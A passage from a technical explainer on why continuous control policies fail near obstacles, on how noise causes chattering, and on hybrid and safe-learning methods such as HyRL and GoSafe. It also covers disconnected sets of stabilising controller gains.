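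Sontag also gives an example without a hole. The state x is a number, and the action u must push it towards zero. The actions that do so satisfy one of two conditions:

(u + 1)² < 2 − x or (u − 1)² < x − 1.

Only the condition on the left can hold up to x = 1, and only the one on the right can hold from x = 2 onwards. At x = 1.5, the working actions lie between −1.71 and −0.29 or between 0.29 and 1.71. A continuous policy that works at both x = 1 and x = 2 must cross the gap between the two sets of working actions somewhere in between, while a policy with a single jump can avoid it. The same is true for the car 21 m from its obstacle.

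Letting the policy depend on time as well as on the state can avoid this problem. Sontag proved that this is enough to stabilise any system with a single state variable. The policy moves the stretch of bad actions slowly towards zero, with the state following behind, and then moves it back so quickly that the state hardly changes. However, time dependence does not help when vehicles start from a ring around a real obstacle. If they all set off at the same time, their positions still vary continuously with their starting points, so the loop argument still applies. A network with memory has the same limitation if its memory always starts with the same contents and changes continuously.

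A wheeled vehicle can face a discontinuous decision even when there is no obstacle. A shopping cart can roll and turn but can't slide sideways, so to reach a spot directly beside it, it must first turn clockwise or anticlockwise. Brockett's theorem shows that no continuous policy based only on the cart's state can make it settle at a chosen position and orientation. Such a policy can exist only if the cart can produce every sufficiently small velocity near the target, and it can't produce a small sideways velocity without turning.

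*Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilization and Safety* (Kvalheim and Koditschek, 2021) extended this test to policies that keep a system inside a safe region. Its example is a wheeled robot that films an experiment. The robot must face within 90 degrees of the experiment, stay between a minimum and maximum distance from it, and avoid n obstacles.

The proof uses the Euler characteristic, which for a flat region in one piece is 1 minus the number of holes. The ring around the experiment has one hole and the n obstacles add n more, so the Euler characteristic is −n. The robot's orientation does not change this number, because the robot can turn on the spot to face the experiment. When the Euler characteristic isn't zero, any continuous velocity field that points into the region all along its boundary must be zero somewhere inside.

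Suppose a continuous policy produces such a pattern. If we subtract a very small sideways velocity everywhere, the pattern still points inwards, so it must also be zero somewhere. There, the robot's own velocity would equal the subtracted velocity, which its wheels cannot produce. So no continuous policy can keep the robot safe in this sense if there is at least one obstacle.

This impossibility depends on both the holes and the wheels, and it holds even without a goal region. But it uses a strict definition of safety, which requires a robot at the boundary of the safe region to move into the interior immediately. A robot that stopped at the boundary would not count as safe, even though it would not collide.

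### How much do rare failures matter?

The failing starts are rare, and how rare they can be depends on how quickly nearby trajectories separate. If a policy has a Lipschitz constant, there is a rate L such that two vehicles that start a distance δ apart are at most δ · e^(Lt) apart after t seconds. Suppose the vehicles keep a constant forward speed, the obstacle blocks a width W, and a continuous policy uses both sides. The vehicles that only just pass on the left and on the right must be at least W apart when they reach the obstacle. Their starts were therefore at least

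W · e^(−Lt)

apart, and some unbroken band of starts at least this wide ends in a collision.

With L = 2 per second and an obstacle that blocks 1 m of road 3 seconds ahead, the band is at least 2.5 mm wide. Unlike the earlier calculation for a single steering decision, this one covers the whole manoeuvre. The result is consistent with the sub-centimetre failures in the simulations. If the starts are spread evenly over 2 m of road, at least 0.12% of them fall inside the band.

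In Bypass, the obstacle lies on the path the vehicle is trying to follow, so real vehicles that have followed the path well arrive near the centre of the road, not evenly spread across it. If their sideways positions have a standard deviation of 5 cm around the centre and the 2.5 mm band is also centred there, about 2% of approaches fail, roughly 16 times as many as with evenly spread starts.

Under a worst-case safety requirement, no permitted start may lead to a collision. A policy that collides from even a tiny fraction of permitted starts therefore fails the requirement.

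Chen and Dang (2026), in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, prove that the best result a continuous network can achieve approaches the true optimum as the network grows, even if the optimal policy jumps. The proof requires that a system following the optimal policy has probability zero of being at a state where the policy jumps when it makes a decision.

The proof separates a small neighbourhood around the jumps from all other states. Outside the neighbourhood, the optimal policy is continuous and a large network can match it closely. Inside, the network may differ greatly from the optimal policy, but the probability of being there can be made as small as desired. Because the objective is bounded, the effect of these errors on its expected value shrinks with that probability.

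Chen and Dang tested this on retirement savings. A retiree starts with 1 million dollars, withdraws between 35,000 and 60,000 dollars a year for 30 years and chooses how to invest the rest. The optimal withdrawals switch abruptly between low and high amounts. The trained networks closely matched the policies that a conventional numerical method found. A retiree whose savings are at the switching point may withdraw an intermediate amount, which does little harm.

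Increasingly steep policies could bring a vehicle's average collision cost as close to zero as desired, but a vehicle that starts inside the remaining unsafe band still collides and incurs the full cost. Convergence in expected value therefore does not meet a worst-case requirement. Chen and Dang note that a uniform bound on the network's error is the wrong goal when the optimal policy is discontinuous.

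Their result also assumes that training finds the best possible network, which gradient methods don't guarantee. The probability condition can fail in driving because a lane-keeping system may place the vehicle exactly on the centre line, where the optimal policy jumps.

### Stopping instead of choosing a side

The proofs by Zou and colleagues require the vehicle to reach the goal by time T. Without this condition, standing still is a feasible continuous policy. A more useful continuous policy steers left if the vehicle starts on the left side, steers right if it starts on the right side, and brakes to a halt in front of the obstacle if it starts in between. This policy meets the worst-case requirement if the vehicle can always stop in time and is safe once it has stopped.

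The stopping distance is v²/(2a) for a speed v and a braking deceleration a. The mobile robot at 0.3 m/s needs about 9 cm if it brakes at 0.5 m/s². A car at 30 m/s needs 56 m even at 8 m/s², and other traffic may hit it after it stops. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air.

Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *A Smooth Penalty-Based Feedback Law for Reactive Obstacle Avoidance with Convergence Guarantees*, give an explicit smooth policy that fails by halting. It controls the velocity of a round robot that can move in any direction. If κ₀ is the velocity that would take the robot towards its goal and η is a vector of length one pointing away from the nearest obstacle, the policy chooses

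u = κ₀ − φ · (κ₀ · η) η.

The term (κ₀ · η) η is the part of the velocity directed towards or away from the obstacle, and φ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much of it to remove. Far from the obstacle, φ is 0 and the robot heads for the goal. As the robot approaches a safety margin around the obstacle, φ rises smoothly. At the margin, φ is 1 whenever κ₀ points towards the obstacle, so the robot can only slide along the margin. A robot that starts outside the margin therefore never collides with the obstacle, whatever the value of κ₀ and whatever the obstacle's shape, provided that the obstacle's distance function is smooth near the margin.

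Sliding fails to bring the robot to its goal if κ₀ points straight at the obstacle, because nothing remains after the policy removes that part. The robot then stops at the margin. For a round obstacle, this happens on the side directly opposite the goal. Let ρ be the radius of the margin and c the distance from its centre to the goal. If κ₀ equals the displacement to the goal per second, a robot on the margin at an angle θ from the stopping point moves away from it at the rate

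dθ/dt = (c/ρ) sin θ.

The robot stays put only if θ is exactly zero. With c = 3 m and ρ = 1 m, making θ a thousand times smaller delays its departure by only about 2.3 seconds. Robots that start within a narrow band would still miss a strict deadline, but they would arrive late instead of colliding.

Smaili and Berkane prove that the robot reaches the goal from almost every start if, at each stopping point, the margin curves more sharply than the curve of equal potential through that point. The potential measures how far the robot is from its goal, so in the simplest case these curves are circles around the goal. A round obstacle always satisfies the condition when the curves are circles. A flat wall fails it, so from a wide range of starts the robot slides to the point on the wall nearest the goal and stays there. Smaili and Berkane suggest stretching the circles into ellipses that are flatter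 near the obstacle, but no ellipse is as flat as a straight wall. If the goal is directly behind a square obstacle like the one in Zou and colleagues' robot test, this policy could therefore leave the robot stuck from many starts.

The method meets the worst-case requirement without a jump for the robots it covers. Smaili and Berkane tested it in simulation with stationary obstacles, and their convergence proof considers only the nearest obstacle at any time. They leave moving obstacles and vehicles with more complex dynamics to future work. A car cannot set its velocity instantly or slide sideways along a margin, so it would need a policy that begins turning or braking much earlier.

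## The same obstacle with noisy sensors

A policy that jumps from steering left to steering right at the centre line, like those MUPO trains, can avoid the unsafe angles in between if the vehicle's position is known exactly. But with measurement errors, a vehicle slightly left of the line may appear to be slightly right of it, so the policy steers it right, back across the line. If the opposite error follows on the other side, the vehicle weaves along the line until it hits the obstacle. Engineers call this rapid switching "chattering".

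### How small errors hold a vehicle on the line

*Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* (Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues, 2006) proves that arbitrarily small measurement errors can have this effect. The theorem covers every policy, continuous or not, that chooses its action from the measured state alone. Let A be the set of states from which the vehicle passes on the left, B the set from which it passes on the right, and M the dividing set where they meet. The theorem assumes that arbitrarily close to every state in M there are some states from which the vehicle stays in A for a while and others from which it stays in B for a while. Then for any ε > 0 and any start within ε of M, some sequence of measurement errors, each smaller than ε, keeps the vehicle within ε of M. In obstacle avoidance, the errors can keep it there long enough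 for it to crash.

The reason is easiest to see if the vehicle's velocity depends only on the measured state. Let x be the true state and x + e the measured one. While the error e stays constant, the measured state moves exactly as the true state would without errors, so if the error puts the measured state in A, the measured state stays there for a while. If the true state is in B during this time, the line segment between the two states crosses M. The segment is shorter than ε, so the true state is within ε of M. When the true state drifts across M into A, a new error puts the measured state in B, and the same argument applies with A and B exchanged.

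The errors can trap the vehicle even if they don't depend on its position. Suppose a vehicle moves sideways at 1 m/s, to the left if its measured position is left of the centre line and to the right otherwise. It measures its position every 0.05 seconds, and the errors alternate between 10 cm to the left and 10 cm to the right. From the centre line, the vehicle first appears to be 10 cm to the left and moves 5 cm left. It then appears to be 5 cm to the right and moves back. This repeats until it reaches the obstacle. The vehicle is trapped in this way from any start between just under 10 cm right of the line and just under 5 cm left of it. This band is much wider than the sub-centimetre one in which the continuous policies of Zou and colleagues failed.

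The theorem proves that harmful errors exist, but many errors are harmless. If the errors in this example were independent and evenly distributed between −10 and +10 cm, a vehicle 5 cm from the line would have a 75% chance of moving further away. Once it was 10 cm away, it would always move in the correct direction. A vehicle that started on the line would have a 0.25⁴ chance, or about 0.4%, of still being trapped after 0.4 seconds.

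Errors from a learned position estimate are less likely to cancel out. A neural network makes the same error every time it receives the same image, so taking more measurements from the same place does not reduce the error. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (Murillo-González and Poveda, 2022) studies vehicles that locate themselves by applying a neural network to camera images, and treats the network's errors as measurement noise.

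Noise also affects continuous policies that stop in front of the obstacle, such as Smaili and Berkane's. Sanfelice and colleagues simulated a similar policy, which combines attraction to a target with repulsion from a small round obstacle. Without noise, the vehicle reached the target even when it started 0.01 units off the line through the obstacle and the target. When sensor errors were chosen to push it towards the balance point in front of the obstacle, it went there from a start 0.1 units off the line.

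### A controller that stores its choice

The remedy that Sanfelice and colleagues propose is a hybrid controller, which combines continuous motion with a stored mode q that changes only in jumps. Each mode has its own control law and a function V_q(x) that measures how far the system still has to go in that mode. The controller follows two rules:

- it may keep mode q while V_q ≤ μ · (the smallest V of any mode);
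- it may switch from q to another mode r when V_q ≥ (μ − λ) · V_r.

With μ − λ greater than 1, the controller switches only when another mode is clearly better, which is a form of hysteresis. The two rules overlap because, if one ended exactly where the other began, a small error could produce a measurement to which neither applied.

Their first example is a robot arm that carries objects from a source on the vertical axis to either of two destinations, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). V₁ and V₂ are quadratic functions of the distance to each destination. The obvious rule, which heads for the nearer destination, is vulnerable to noise near the axis. The hybrid controller uses μ = 2 and λ = 0.7, so in mode 1 the arm may continue to the left-hand destination while V₁ ≤ 2V₂ and may switch once V₁ ≥ 1.3V₂. (A further parameter, γ = 0.5, lets the arm keep its mode whenever V_q ≤ 0.5, which holds close to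 the destination it is heading for.)

If V₁ and V₂ are squared distances, the first possible switch on the straight line between the destinations is where

(x + 1)² = 1.3 · (1 − x)², which gives x ≈ 0.066.

Replacing 1.3 by 2 shows that the arm has to switch at x ≈ 0.17. In mode 2, the corresponding points are −0.066 and −0.17. Between −0.066 and 0.066, the arm therefore keeps moving towards its current destination.

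In one simulation the arm starts at (−0.005, 1), almost on the axis. Suppose it is in mode 1 and a measurement error of 0.05 makes its horizontal position appear to be 0.045. The obvious rule would send it right. At this height the hybrid controller cannot switch until the measured position reaches 0.13, so the arm continues left, and each step takes it further from the switching point. Even if a larger error causes a switch, the measured V_q falls by a factor of at least 1.3, because the controller switches only when the new mode is that much better.

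Sanfelice and colleagues give two limits on the noise, about 0.1 and 0.12. The first is the distance between the point where the arm may switch modes and the point where it must. Larger errors can leave the controller without an applicable rule. The second is the distance between the switching points of the two modes, which they treat as the largest error that cannot reverse a switch. This limit is too high if the errors can change sign. Errors of +0.07 and −0.07 can trigger a switch in each direction while the arm stays close to x = 0. To prevent this, the distance between the switching points must be more than twice the largest error, which limits the errors to about 0.066 in this example.

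Each mode covers a region with only one way around the obstacle. The region for passing below excludes a wedge that contains the obstacle and opens upwards, and the one for passing above excludes a wedge that opens downwards. Neither region has a hole, so a continuous policy can reach the target from anywhere within it. With μ = 1.1 and λ = 0.09, the vehicle may switch modes when the other mode is only 1% better. In one simulation, errors of magnitude 0.08 pushed a vehicle in the "below" mode into the switching zone, where it switched once and then passed above the obstacle.

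The theorems on continuous policies do not rule out this controller, because the same position can lead to two different actions, depending on the stored mode.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, tested whether standard reinforcement learning produces policies with the same weakness. They used two common algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network that outputs the mean and spread of a distribution over continuous actions. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future reward of each action on a fixed list and chooses the best, so its action can jump.

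A policy was trained with PPO to move a point round a circle to a target. The reward increases as the point gets closer to the target, so the policy takes the shorter way, clockwise from the upper half of the circle and anticlockwise from the lower half. With measurement noise of magnitude 0.1, the point reached the target from starts on either side, but when it started exactly opposite the target, it was still close to its start after four seconds.

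In the DQN task, a vehicle moves forward at a constant speed of 1 and chooses a sideways speed of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. It has to pass an obstacle and reach the point (3, 0). With noise of magnitude 0.1 in its measured sideways position y, the vehicle passed on one side when it started at y = 0.15 and on the other side when it started at y = −0.15. When it started at y = 0, it crashed into the obstacle. It could not slow down to wait for better measurements.

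These are single demonstrations rather than estimates of a failure rate, and a start exactly on the dividing line is the hardest case. *MultiHyRL* (de Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024), a later study, isolates the effect of noise by testing the same starts with and without it. The vehicle can turn and control its forward speed, and a PPO policy steers it using a bird's-eye image of nearby obstacles. Even without noise, the vehicle got stuck in front of an obstacle from a few starts, because the continuous policy interpolates between going left and going right. With noise that changed sign at every time step, it got stuck from many more starts.

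Training with noisy or adversarial measurements can make a policy more robust in general, but de Priester and colleagues point out that it does not eliminate chattering if the policy still has no memory.

### One policy for each side

Hysteresis-Based RL (HyRL), the method in the 2022 study, adds a stored mode to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. It first trains an ordinary policy, then searches for the policy's critical points, which are states where small displacements in opposite directions lead to diverging routes. In the obstacle task, these points lie in front of the obstacle near the centre line. They divide the state space into two regions, one for each way around the obstacle.

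The next step makes the regions overlap. For each region, the method starts near the critical points and runs the motion backwards in time under that region's policy. This finds states across the dividing line from which the policy could have led to those starting points, and the method adds them to the region. On the circle, half a second of backward motion extended the clockwise region from 180 to about 203 degrees, measured from the target, and the other region by a similar amount. The two regions then overlapped by about 47 degrees.

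HyRL then trains a new policy on each extended region, starting from the original network. Each policy has to learn only one way around the obstacle, so neither has to jump or change steeply near the dividing line. De Priester and colleagues argue that this second round of training is therefore no more demanding than the first. In operation, the controller keeps its current policy until the measured state leaves that policy's region, then switches to the other.

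The tests of HyRL used five starts in each task, with both initial modes and the same noise signals as the tests of the original policies. The point on the circle reached its target every time, including from the side opposite the target, and the vehicle got past the obstacle every time. When a run started inside the overlap, the initial mode determined the direction.

The designer has to know a bound on the noise, because de Priester and colleagues require the overlap to be wider than the noise magnitude. As with the two destinations, noise that alternates between its extremes requires twice that width. The overlap on the circle is 0.82 radians, far more than the 0.2 that noise of magnitude 0.1 would require. For the obstacle, the reported starting points show only that the overlap is at least 0.11 wide, which does not rule out chattering under alternating noise. The runs may have succeeded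 because the overlap was wider than that or because the noise did not alternate in the worst way.

HyRL also fails if the search misses critical points. The search in *MultiHyRL* places a pair of starting states on opposite sides of each point on a grid, simulates both, and keeps the points where the two routes diverge most. It then repeats the process with closer pairs. This can find a narrow band that random test starts would probably miss, so the search is also useful for testing a policy without hysteresis. The search normally requires a simulator that can start from any state, although a designer can use recorded training runs instead if they cover the critical areas well enough.

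### Several obstacles and unknown surroundings

With several obstacles, a vehicle can chatter between obstacles as well as between sides. De Priester and colleagues therefore store both the side on which to pass and the obstacle the vehicle is currently avoiding. They train the two policies with a single obstacle and use a change of coordinates to apply the regions to others. The zones of neighbouring obstacles overlap, so small errors cannot make the vehicle alternate between obstacles.

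In simulations with eight and ten obstacles, the hybrid policy reached the target from every tested start. The tests covered no noise, position errors of 0.2 units, heading errors of 0.3, and smaller errors of both kinds. Without noise, the hybrid policy usually took a slightly longer route than the ordinary policy. The main results assume stationary obstacles of equal size, far enough apart that only one appears in the image at a time. The noise shifts or rotates the whole image but does not blur it.

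Murillo-González and Poveda proved that a hybrid controller using a learned position estimate can steer a vehicle around one obstacle and as close to the target as desired, provided the estimate is accurate enough. The proof assumes enough training images to keep the estimate's error below a chosen bound throughout the region where the vehicle moves. In simulation, the controller also worked with added noise and a camera that failed to deliver an image half the time.

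Other hybrid controllers don't use learning. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2021) presents a controller that handles any number of ellipsoidal obstacles in two or more dimensions. It switches between heading for the target and sliding round an obstacle towards one of two auxiliary points. The controller in *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control* (Sawant, Polushin and Tayebi, 2024) needs only a range sensor and works with convex obstacles of any shape, as long as the robot fits between them. In three dimensions there are infinitely many ways round an obstacle, so this controller keeps the robot in one plane through the obstacle and the target until the direct path is clear. Both controllers assume that the robot can set its velocity directly, which a car cannot do.

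*Hybrid Minimum-Seeking in Synergistic Lyapunov Functions* (2024) extends the approach to vehicles whose response to a command has an unknown sign. In its simulation, a disturbance designed to trap the vehicle behind an obstacle did so when the controller had no hysteresis. The hybrid controller steered the vehicle to the target under the same disturbance.

### Decisions that take too long

A hybrid controller still has to compare V₁ with 1.3V₂, and the two can be arbitrarily close. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) argues that no device can guarantee a discrete decision based on a continuous input within a fixed time. The name comes from a puzzle about a donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

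Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1. The donkey's position after time t depends continuously on where it started. A donkey that starts at either bale stays there, so by continuity some starting positions must leave it between the bales after time t, however large t is. The same reasoning applies to a driver who has to cross a railway before a train arrives or wait for it to pass. The car's position when the train arrives varies continuously with when the car reached the crossing, so if the car reaches the crossing at certain times, it will be on the track when the train arrives.

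A rule such as "stop if you are undecided" does not avoid the problem, because the driver then has to decide whether he is undecided. Random disturbances do not avoid it either. They make it practically impossible to hold the donkey at the balance point on purpose, but they can also push it there by accident. In a note on the history of *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport suspects that some drivers hit telephone poles because they cannot choose a side in time. He offers no accident data, and the paper calls the question open.

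The principle seems to contradict the proofs that hybrid controllers work from every starting state, but those proofs assume that the stored mode changes instantly. In a real circuit, the mode is a voltage, for example 0 volts for left and 5 volts for right, and it can stay near 2.5 volts for a while. One part of the circuit may then read it as left and another as right. Computer engineers call this the arbiter problem, and Lamport believes it probably made some early computers fail once or twice a week.

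Hysteresis makes a slow decision less harmful. Keeping the current mode and changing it are both safe at the switching point, so the vehicle can continue on its current side while the comparison settles. A policy without memory has no current side to keep to and has to decide again with each new measurement. But hysteresis does not limit how long the comparison takes, and it does not supply the first mode. A fixed default, such as always starting with "left", avoids this first decision only if the default is safe from every starting point.

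Engineers cannot eliminate the risk, but they can make it negligible by allowing more time. Lamport explains that in a well-designed circuit, the probability of still being undecided falls exponentially with time. In a simple model, a small imbalance in the circuit grows in proportion to e^(t/τ), so the circuit is still undecided after a time t only if the initial imbalance was smaller than a constant times e^(−t/τ). With τ = 1 nanosecond, waiting 50 nanoseconds reduces the probability by a factor of about 5 · 10²¹. Computers therefore delay their response to an external signal by a few instructions.

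The band of starts that lead to a collision also shrinks exponentially under a continuous policy, but much more slowly. In the earlier example, it was still 1/400 of the obstacle's width after three seconds. Under a continuous policy, the side is settled only as the vehicle's possible paths slowly separate. A controller with a stored mode chooses the side in a circuit, which can settle millions of times faster, and then moves the vehicle to that side.

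The vehicle still needs room to carry out the choice. If the car from the earlier example, which travels at 20 m/s, has been driving straight ahead, both sides are still available in a strip whose width depends on the distance left:

| Distance to the obstacle | Width of the strip where both sides are safe |
|---|---|
| 30 m | 5.2 m |
| 21 m | 0.6 m |
| 20 m | 0.2 m |
| 19.5 m | almost zero |

The overlap between the modes has to fit inside this strip. If position errors can reach 10 cm in either direction, the overlap has to be more than 20 cm wide, so the car must stop switching sides about 20 m before the obstacle, regardless of later sensor readings.

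A car that can stop in front of the obstacle has more time to decide, but an aircraft cannot stop. Lamport considers an aircraft that has to fly past a balloon. It can climb or dive as well as turn, so it has a continuous range of ways around the balloon. If aircraft that start far enough east, west, above or below all pass the balloon on the side where they started, continuity again implies that some starting positions in between lead to a collision.

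## Controller gains whose stable values lie in separate ranges

In the cases so far, the unsafe gap lay between actions or routes. It can also lie between settings of the controller itself, where it traps a search that takes small steps. This can happen without any obstacle, even when every setting gives a smooth policy.

### One gain with two stable ranges

Take a machine whose output y responds to its input u according to

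y‴ + y″ + y′ − y = u″ + u′ + 5u,

where each prime stands for one derivative with respect to time, in seconds. Engineers write this as the transfer function (s² + s + 5)/(s³ + s² + s − 1). Left alone, the machine runs away, and a small deviation doubles about every 1.3 seconds. A controller measures y and applies u = −ky, so the gain k is the only number to tune. Substituting this into the equation gives

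y‴ + (1 + k)y″ + (1 + k)y′ + (5k − 1)y = 0.

The solutions are made up of terms e^(st), where s is a root of s³ + (1 + k)s² + (1 + k)s + (5k − 1). The system is stable if every root has a negative real part, because every term then dies out. The Routh test checks this without finding the roots. For s³ + as² + bs + c, it requires that a, b and c are positive and that ab > c. Here that means k > 0.2 and (1 + k)² > 5k − 1. The second condition rearranges to

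(k − 1)(k − 2) > 0,

so the system is stable for gains between 0.2 and 1 and again for gains above 2.

The gains 0.9 and 2.1 are both stable, but their average, 1.5, is unstable because 2.5² = 6.25 is less than 6.5. At this gain the output oscillates with an amplitude that doubles about every 49 seconds.

Gradient descent can tune k to make disturbances die out as fast as possible. Starting from 0.9, it lowers the gain and settles at about 0.28, where the slowest term decays at 0.43 per second. Starting from 2.1, it keeps raising the gain, and the decay rate approaches 0.5 per second, exceeding the lower range's best rate once k passes about 27. A search that starts at 0.9 and takes small steps never reaches those higher gains, because the oscillation dies out more slowly as k approaches 1, so each improving step moves k away from the gap between the ranges. The difference in decay rate is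 modest here, and an engineer might prefer the lower range anyway, since high gains amplify sensor noise.

Two stabilising choices of gains can have an unstable average even when no gap separates them. Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019), in *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains*, show this for a system with three state variables and a controller that measures all of them. One choice of gains gives the polynomial s³ + 5s² + 5s + 24 and another gives s³ + s² + s + 0.9. Both pass the Routh test, but their average, s³ + 3s² + 3s + 12.45, fails it. Because the controller measures the full state, the stabilising gains still form a single component, so a search can get from one choice to the other along a curved path.

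### How many components there can be

For a system with n state variables, a single gain has at most n/2 stable ranges, rounded up. Stability can change only at gains where a root reaches the imaginary axis. There are at most n such gains, and they divide the possible gain values into at most n + 1 ranges. The stable ranges cannot extend to infinity in both directions, so the limit follows if stable and unstable ranges alternate. The example above reaches this limit, with two stable ranges for n = 3.

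Bu and colleagues found a system in which two stable ranges have no unstable range between them and meet at a single gain, at which an oscillation neither grows nor shrinks. They proved that the same limit holds in such cases and gave an algorithm that computes all the stable ranges. An engineer who has a model and one gain to tune can therefore search every range, so separate ranges are a problem mainly when there are many gains or no model.

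Many gains are normal in decentralised control, where each of several local controllers sees only part of a system such as a power grid. Feng and Lavaei (2020), in *Connectivity Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Static Decentralized Controllers*, constructed a chain of n state variables with n − 1 gains. The system is stable exactly when every gain kᵢ satisfies

(fᵢ + kᵢ)(hᵢ + kᵢ) > 0,

where fᵢ and hᵢ describe how strongly neighbouring variables act on each other. With fᵢ = −1 and hᵢ = 2, every gain must be below −2 or above 1. Each gain has this choice independently of the others, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ components. Twenty gains give more than a million.

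Any of these components could contain the optimum, because every stabilising controller is the unique optimum for some quadratic cost. Without knowing where the optimum lies, a local search may need an exponential number of starting points. Feng and Lavaei prove that some of these problems still have exponentially many local minima even when the search can pass through unstable controllers at a large penalty.

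The first construction is somewhat artificial because each gain acts in two places. In the second, each gain acts once, and the number of components is at least a Fibonacci number, about 1.3 million for n = 30. Even if the fᵢ and hᵢ are random, the expected number is at least (3/2)ⁿ⁻², or about 85,000 for n = 30. *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019) gives another construction in which the number of components grows exponentially. *Aggressive Local Search for Constrained Optimal Control Problems with Many Local Minima* (Ding, Feng and Lavaei, 2019) studies numerical methods for finding the global optimum in such problems.

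These are worst cases, and damping can join the components. Feng and Lavaei give an example with three state variables and two gains, k₂ and k₃, whose stable values form four separate regions. When they made each variable decay slightly faster on its own, the four regions merged. By the Routh test, k₂ can then cross its gap as long as k₃ is above about 2.4, and k₃ can cross its gap as long as k₂ is above about 3.4. They also prove that the stabilising controllers of highly damped systems form a single component, regardless of which measurements each controller receives.

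### Two components with the same controllers

In LQG control, the two possible components hold equivalent controllers, as a small example in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* shows. The system is x′ = x + u, and the controller has one internal variable ξ, which serves as its memory:

ξ′ = aξ + bx, u = cξ.

These equations leave out the noise because it does not affect stability. The combined system is stable when a < −1 and bc < a. The product bc is then always negative, so b cannot be zero. The stable values therefore form two separate components, one with b > 0 and c < 0 and the other with b < 0 and c > 0.

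If the controller stores −ξ instead of ξ, both b and c change sign. This moves the controller to the other component, but it still produces the same input u for the same measurements. Larger LQG controllers have the same symmetry, with an invertible matrix of negative determinant in place of the minus sign. By contrast, the gains 0.9 and 2.1 in the earlier example make the machine behave differently, and no change of coordinates turns one into the other.

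The split does not hinder search, but averaging controllers from the separate sets can produce an unstable one. For example, the controllers (a, b, c) = (−2, −2, 2) and (−2, 2, −2) behave identically, but their average, (−2, 0, 0), does not use the measurement and applies no input, so the system's state grows without bound.

The two components join if a controller with fewer internal variables can stabilise the system. They also join if the controller may respond directly to the measurement, as in u = cξ + dx, because d can then keep the system stable while b passes through zero. Even within one component, gradient descent can stall at a controller that is not globally optimal, but only if some of that controller's memory is redundant.

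### Tuning on a real machine

Without a model, an engineer has to try each setting on the machine, and a bad setting can break it. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, chooses the next setting to try. According to *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), SafeOpt was the first of a family of algorithms that combine Gaussian processes with limits on how fast a function can change, and it is designed to avoid all failures.

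Each trial with a setting a yields two numbers: the reward, and the safety margin g(a), which is the smallest distance to a constraint during the trial. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses the trials so far to predict both numbers for every setting, with an interval around each prediction that is wider where there are few trials nearby. SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that the engineer knows to be safe and repeats three steps:

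1. It adds a setting a′ to the safe set if some safe setting a satisfies l(a) − L·|a − a′| ≥ 0, where l(a) is the lower end of the interval for the margin at a, and L is the margin's Lipschitz constant.
2. Within the safe set, it picks out the settings that might have the highest reward and those whose trial might allow it to add new settings.
3. It tries the setting among these with the widest interval.

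If the margin at a gain of 0.7 is at least 0.3 and L = 2, SafeOpt can add all gains within 0.15 of 0.7 to its safe set. As it approaches the edge of a stable range, the margin shrinks, and so does the range of gains it can add.

The first step also shows why SafeOpt cannot reach a separate region. If a satisfies the condition for a′, it also satisfies the condition for every setting on the straight line between them. The whole line is then safe, so a′ lies in the same component as a. An algorithm that adds settings only in this way cannot cross a gap, however many trials it runs.

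### Crossing the gap with a backup controller

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that an engineer can interrupt a trial. SafeOpt treats a setting as safe or unsafe for the whole trial. But a robot with a bad controller usually takes some time to fail, and a good controller can take over before it does. GoSafe therefore also learns which states each known controller can recover from.

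GoSafe has three stages and always runs the earliest one that still has something useful to try:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting state.
2. It tests safe combinations of settings and starting states, which shows which controllers can serve as backups and in which states. This can already reveal a new region of settings, because two regions may be separate for the usual start but connected for other starts.
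3. It tries settings from anywhere in the range and monitors the state. If the state reaches the border of the region from which a backup can recover, the backup takes over.

When a trial in the third stage finishes without interruption, GoSafe adds its setting to the safe set and returns to the first stage to explore around it. If the trial is interrupted, GoSafe puts the setting aside and may try it again if the region of recoverable states grows.

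In the example with one gain, GoSafe could use k = 0.3 as the backup and try k = 1.5. The oscillation would grow until the backup took over. GoSafe could then try k = 2.1, where the oscillation would die out, and explore the upper range from there. However, if the trials were too short, GoSafe might accept an unstable gain. At k = 1.5, the oscillation grows by only about 15% in ten seconds, so a short trial might end before the state reached the border.

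Baumann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial ever violates a constraint. This probability covers the whole series of trials, so with δ = 0.01 there is at most a 1% chance of any violation during learning. To obtain the guarantee, the algorithm has to make its intervals √β standard deviations wide on either side, where

√β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here σ describes the measurement noise, γ measures how much information the trials can provide, and B limits how irregular the reward and margin functions can be. The designer must supply B before knowing these functions, and the guarantee may fail if B is too small.

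The proof that GoSafe finds the best setting also requires that the robot's state under that setting never reach the border of the region GoSafe can learn to be safe. If the best setting first swings the robot past this border, GoSafe interrupts every trial of it and so cannot find it.

The team tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances by turning a horizontal arm. GoSafe tuned two gains, one for the pole's angle and one for the arm's, and both angles had to stay below 90 degrees. It ran 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second. In the third stage, the backup stopped most trials early, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region. The best controller there earned a slightly higher reward than the best one in the original region. The team ran the whole algorithm several times, and the pole never fell.

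A standard method that only discourages unsafe settings found a similarly good controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but it caused 10 failures in the first run and 7 in the second. GoSafe's extra trials are therefore worthwhile mainly when failures have serious consequences. GoSafe improved only slightly on SafeOpt for this pendulum, but on another machine the separate region could contain a much better controller or no better one.

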